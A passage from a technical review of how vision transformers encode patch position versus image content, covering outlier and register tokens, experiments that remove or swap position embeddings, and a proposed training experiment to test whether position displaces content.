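| DINOv2-S | 37 × 37 | 28.1 | 19.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| DeiT-III-M | 14 × 14 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 14 × 14 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| Swin-S | 8 × 8 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 7 × 7 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 69.3 | 63.5 |

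(The grid sizes follow from the study's baseline, which is the average error of always guessing the centre of the image.)

The result for DINOv2-G replicates, with a larger gap in position accuracy than in the original study. DINOv2-S has no distinct group of high-norm tokens, so its "outliers" are the ordinary tokens with the highest norms, and they differ less from the other tokens.

In DeiT-III-M and OpenCLIP-B, outliers predict the class about 10 points more accurately than ordinary tokens do, but their exact-position accuracy is similar. The study's text describes outliers in these smaller networks as worse at predicting position, but in OpenCLIP-B they are slightly better. These networks are a weak test of whether image content displaces position information, because even their ordinary tokens reach only about 7% exact-position accuracy, which leaves little to lose.

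PVT-b2's perfect score may not be evidence of how its tokens encode position. Two per cent of a 49-cell grid is about one outlier per image. If that outlier always appeared in the same cell, a classifier could always guess that cell and be right. Clustering could also explain why OpenCLIP-B's outliers have slightly better exact accuracy than its ordinary tokens but a larger average error, 6.38 cells compared with 3.87. A classifier that often guessed one common cell would sometimes be exactly right and otherwise be far off.

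DINOv2's outliers also cluster, and Darcet and colleagues found them more often near the border. At some grid positions, more than 20% of tokens were outliers. They attribute this to people usually photographing objects in the centre, which leaves background at the edges. A position classifier can benefit from this pattern, so its 22.8% accuracy on outliers may partly reflect where they tend to occur.

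The replication also shows that the same tokens can hold a good deal of information about both position and class. DINOv2-S tokens have only 384 dimensions, half as many as ViT-B's. From the ordinary tokens, one linear classifier picks the right cell out of 1,369 in 28.1% of cases, with an average error of 1.07 cells, and another picks the right class out of 1,000 in 55.6% of cases.

*Outlier Tokens Drive Attention Patterns in Vision Transformers* (Nagini, Akhil and colleagues, 2026) reports similar probes, but the results add little. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the position scores were between 95 and 100%, which leaves little room for a difference. In DeiT-III, high-norm tokens predicted both position and pixels slightly better than ordinary tokens did, yet the paper concludes that high-norm tokens lose local detail.

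### How far outliers can explain the decline

Outlier tokens are too rare to explain the loss of position information across a whole network. If 2.37% of tokens lost all position information, overall accuracy would fall by at most 2.4 percentage points. With the 18.9-point gap that Darcet and colleagues measured between outlier and ordinary tokens, it would fall by only about 0.4 points (0.0237 × 18.9). Exact-position accuracy in the supervised ViT-B falls by 92 points between block 0 and block 11, so most of that loss must occur in ordinary tokens.

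When Darcet and colleagues trained networks with register tokens, the outliers disappeared and a register served the same function. In one comparison, a classifier recognised aircraft with 73.3% accuracy from outliers in the network without registers, and with 71.1% accuracy from the register in the network that had them. Accuracy from ordinary patch tokens was 15.5% and 14.5%, respectively.

Position accuracy was 66.3% for the ordinary tokens of a network without registers and 65.8% for all patch tokens of a network with four registers. The extra storage that registers provide therefore had little effect on ordinary tokens. It is less clear whether background patches that would otherwise have become outliers kept their position information. If these patches made up 2.37% of the total and their accuracy was still about 20 points lower than the rest, the average would fall by about the observed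 0.5 points. Chance differences between the two trained networks could also explain the gap.

A more precise test would compare the same patch with and without the global information. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced outliers to a sparse set of "register neurons", which add high-norm values to the affected tokens. Adding registers at test time, without retraining, gave performance comparable to that of networks with trained registers. If a newly trained probe could locate a background patch only after its outlier had moved to such a register, that would be direct evidence that global information displaces position.

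### What networks lose when researchers remove position

If position uses capacity that content could use, removing it should improve the features, or at least not harm them. *What DINO saw* tested this by setting DINOv2-S's learned position embeddings to zero and fine-tuning the network to reproduce its original output tokens. One version had no position signal, and another used ALiBi's distance penalty, with distances wrapping around at the image edges.

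They then trained linear classifiers to label each part of an image, using the VOC 2012 dataset. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. The table also gives scores for transformed test images, for which they reversed the transformation on the features before classifying them.

| Network | Original images | Shifted, with wrap-around | Upside down | Rotated 90° |
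|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.456 |
| Fine-tuned without position | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.482 | 0.436 |
| Fine-tuned with ALiBi | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.499 | 0.445 |

On the original images, the scores differ by only 0.012. On ADE20K, a harder dataset with more classes, they range from 0.235 to 0.240. These tasks evidently require little position information in the output tokens.

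The upside-down images help separate the effects of position and patch content. Flipping an image moves its patches and inverts the pixels within them. A network without a position signal cannot detect the move, so its loss of 0.275 must come from the inverted pixels. DINOv2 lost nearly the same amount, 0.286, which suggests the altered positions contributed little.

The experiment cannot rule out competition, however. The researchers trained the altered networks to copy DINOv2, so they did not expect these networks to learn richer features than the original. Even if removing position freed room for image content, the scores would have had little chance to improve. The original network had also learned its features with a position signal, so the result does not show that a network could learn equally good ones without it. To find out, researchers would have to train DINOv2 from scratch both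 with and without a position signal.

Removing position did cause problems that don't show up in the average scores. The version without a position signal could not distinguish a white cat's shoulder from the white background in one image, or a cell's white organelles (its internal structures) from the background in another. The ALiBi version had less difficulty because its attention depends on the distance between patches. When the researchers enlarged an image to 1,246 pixels, both versions focused more on local colour and texture, especially the one without position.

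INSID3 removed positional directions from DINOv3 and left point matching intact, which also suggests that such tasks need little position information. *What DINO saw* also tested the denoising layer from *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024), which was trained to remove artefacts that recur largely independently of image content. That layer left most of the position information in place, so it is a poor test of what happens when position information is removed.

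### Interference when labels are scarce

Even if a token has room for both position and content, position can mislead a classifier trained on the tokens. *What DINO saw* trained a classifier on short labelled lines drawn on five microscope images of nickel alloys, then used it to label 17 others. The classifier's inputs were the network's features and standard image measurements, such as edges and blurs.

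With the first set of labels, the overlap score was 0.29 using DINOv2's features and 0.57 using those of the ALiBi version. With more labels, the best scores were 0.69 and 0.75, respectively. When only a few places have labels, one material may happen to have most of its labels on the left. A classifier can then learn to identify the material by its position instead of its appearance. More labels, spread across the image, make that shortcut less useful.

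The same preprint compared seven networks on other microscope images with few labels. When the classifier used only the networks' features, self-supervised networks tended to do better than supervised ones, even though position was easier to decode from their features. When the researchers added the standard image measurements to the classifier's inputs, networks with less position information did better. So a network's features can contain both richer image content and more position information, and whether the position information hurts performance depends on what else the classifier can use.

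### Giving patches the wrong position

Networks with added position embeddings rely heavily on position. Mannes and colleagues edited the roughly 20 positional features that their sparse autoencoders had found at block 2, leaving the rest of each token unchanged. The table gives the resulting ImageNet accuracy in per cent. The last two rows show the effect of changing the position embeddings at the input instead.

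| Edit | Supervised ViT-B | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Positional features from the same cell of another image | 80.8 | 77.9 | 80.7 |
| Positional features from another cell of the same image | 56.0 | 53.7 | 49.3 |
| Positional features zeroed | 61.5 | 56.6 | 65.2 |
| Equally active non-positional features zeroed | 76.6 | 75.3 | 79.1 |
| Position embeddings zeroed | 24.9 | 28.3 | 40.0 |
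| Position embeddings permuted | 28.5 | 29.7 | 23.1 |

Both swaps give a patch features from elsewhere, but only the swap within an image gives it the wrong position. That swap reduces performance by 24.8, 24.2 and 31.4 points more than the swap between images. In one example, it changed the supervised network's prediction from a coffee pot to a water jug, although the pixels stayed the same.

Part of the loss could come from a contradiction inside the token, because the edited features indicate one cell while position information in the rest of the token still indicates another. But permuting the embeddings at the input lowers accuracy even more, and it creates no such conflict because it moves all of a patch's position information together. Across these three networks and DeiT-III, permuting the embeddings lowered accuracy by 49 to 58 points, and setting them to zero lowered it by 41 to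 61.

The researchers tested the supervised network and DeiT-III on 5,000 images and the other two on 1,000. The differences are far too large for sampling error to explain, but the experiments come from one unreplicated preprint.

These losses show how much trained networks depend on position, not how much the task requires it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' "bag of patches" model classified almost as well as their standard network, and DINOv2 kept its segmentation score after fine-tuning without a position signal. A network can apparently learn to work without position, but one that has learned to use it performs poorly when researchers suddenly remove it.

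A network may also use position in early blocks to combine neighbouring parts of an object, and later retain only the result. Class information would then rise as position information fell, just as it would if content displaced position. To test this, researchers could repeat the feature swaps at later blocks. If the swaps stopped affecting classification while position was still decodable, classification would no longer depend on position by the time that information disappeared.

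### Position and content overlap in photographs

In photographs, a patch's position and its content share some information. A probe can predict position from content such as sky, and a classifier can use position to help predict what a patch shows.

Suppose the share of patches that show sky falls steadily from 60% in the top row of a 14-row grid to zero in the bottom row. Let s be 1 for sky and 0 otherwise, and let r be the row number. Then s has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, r has a variance of 16.25, and their covariance is −0.75. A regression that knows only whether a patch is sky can predict its row with

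R² = 0.75² / (16.25 × 0.21) ≈ 0.16

A network with no position signal could reach this position score by detecting sky. Better sky detection would raise both its position score and its semantic score, even if content was displacing the position signal.

The overlap also makes it hard to remove position without removing image content. Subtracting the average token at each grid cell would remove 16% of the variance of a feature that detects sky, because that much of the variance is predictable from the row. A semantic score could therefore fall even if the network had never used its position signal to recognise anything.

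Position can also help a classifier interpret ambiguous content. A pale grey patch, for example, might fit sky and road equally well. If sky is nine times as common as road at that height in the image, knowing the height raises the probability of sky from 50% to 90%.

DINOv2's segmentation classifier seems to rely little on such cues, because its score fell by only 0.002 when the researchers shifted the images. But a small shift would change these cues only slightly. *What DINO saw* suggests that position tends to average out when the classifier has enough training images.

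To reduce the overlap between position and content, researchers could choose test patches so that each type of content appears equally often in every grid cell. They could also measure position on shuffled patches and content on intact images, although the network may process shuffled and intact images differently.

### How to test for displacement

Position seems to work with image content rather than compete with it in the early blocks of networks with added position embeddings, since wrong positions there make classification worse. The evidence for later blocks is much less decisive. Outlier tokens suggest that global information can dominate individual tokens, but most tokens are not outliers, and DINOv2's ordinary tokens hold information about both position and class.

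SAM gives another reason to doubt that content must displace position. It classifies about as well as the supervised ViT-B but keeps far more exact position in its late blocks. However, both networks predict from the class token. Researchers would need to measure how much class information the patch tokens contain to compare position and content in the same tokens.

None of these studies varied how strongly a network encodes position during training while measuring both kinds of information at every block. Researchers could do this by adding a second training goal:

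loss = task loss + λ × position loss

The position loss would penalise errors in predicting a patch's cell from its late token, so networks trained with larger values of λ should retain more position information. For each network, the researchers would train two probes on the same blocks, one for position and one for the content of individual patches. The baseline would be a standard vision transformer with λ set to zero.

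If encoding position leaves less capacity for content, semantic accuracy should fall as λ increases, and fall more in networks with narrower tokens. If position helps, semantic accuracy should rise, at least for small values of λ. No change would suggest that the two can coexist.

A fall would still need careful interpretation, because two training goals can interfere with each other even when the tokens have plenty of room. Testing several token widths would help, since this interference need not shrink as tokens get wider. Repeating the experiment with register tokens would show whether any remaining conflict comes from patches that the network uses to store global information.
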